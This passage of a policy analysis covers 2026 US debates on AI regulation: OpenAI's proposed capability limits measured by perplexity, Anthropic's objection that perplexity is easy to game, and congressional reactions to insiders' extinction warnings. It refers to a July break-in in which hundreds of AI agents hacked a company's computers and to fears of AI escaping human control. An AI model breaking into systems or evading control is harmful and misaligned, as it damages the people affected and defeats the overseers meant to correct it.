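On 30 November, two months after the accord, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much more demanding agreement. AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender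 human control.

Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A limit would presumably forbid a laboratory from lowering perplexity below an agreed level until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

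Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

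The proposal is hard to class as moderate. Development would continue, but a laboratory that could not demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop at the limit, perhaps for years. In that respect it is closer to the draft SAFE AI Act than to an audit rule. It is also only a suggested agreement between companies, so a developer that refused to join could continue past the limit, which would give the others a strong reason to leave.

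The September warnings may have made it easier for Altman and Brockman to speak openly of never building superintelligence. But the move toward the November proposal had begun by July, when OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability, according to Scribner. The November proposal is more specific about how to do that.

### What else could explain the response

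The July break-in is the most serious rival explanation. It gave lawmakers a reason to worry about loss of control that did not depend on predictions. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins when they pressed for a vote, and the accord's promise about unintended hacking addresses them rather than extinction. Before September, OpenAI and Anthropic had also stopped some development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards.

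The surge of public statements began after Coxon's post rather than right after the break-in, so the warnings probably caused some of it. The timing is imperfect evidence, because Congress was away for much of August and members had fewer chances to respond publicly to anything. The break-in and the warnings probably also reinforced each other. A prediction that AI might escape human control is easier to believe a few weeks after hundreds of AI agents have broken into a company's computers.

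Legislative activity in September is weak evidence that the warnings had an effect, because bills were already in preparation. By 9 September Scribner had listed several more proposals, including the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. By 14 September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), too many to have been drafted in six days. The clearest case is the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which gained "momentum" on 10 September, about when Klobuchar had promised in July that it would move.

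Who gives a warning matters as much as its content. Researchers had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement about it in 2023, so the claim alone can't explain why Congress reacted so strongly in September 2026. The new elements were an employee who gave up his shares, colleagues who put numbers on the risk, and recent evidence of AI agents out of control. An outside campaigner who repeated Coxon's words should not expect the same response.

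A drawback of warnings from inside the industry is that when people say the technology they are building may kill everyone, a politician can reply that they should stop building it, as Johnson nearly did. That reply leaves out the competitive pressure that makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. An outside scientist would be less open to that reply because she isn't building the technology.

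The dates suggest that the four bills would have had much the same history up to the election without the warnings. The calls for a special session and a select committee are more likely to have resulted from the warnings. The White House meeting was probably a result too, at least in its timing, because Johnson announced it while answering questions about the industry's fears. The most direct result of the extinction warnings may therefore have been an agreement that mentioned no penalties.

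### The election and the next Congress

The midterms limited what any warning could achieve. When Coxon posted, the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess. Democrats could also hope to pass a better bill, and get the credit for it, if they won a majority. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called the issue "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, since even the industry wanted regulation.

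Landsman's optimism is hard to reconcile with the previous six months. Companies, safety groups and both parties had all said they wanted some form of federal oversight, but they still disagreed about preemption, who should test models and whether officials should be able to block one.

Lieu had privately proposed a select committee to Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, but in September Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won. Some members worried that it would take work from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. Such a committee could hold regular hearings on extinction risk, which no moderate bill had secured by then. It could also delay legislation while its members learned the subject.

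Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless he changes his mind, an audit law will need many Republican votes whichever party holds the majority.
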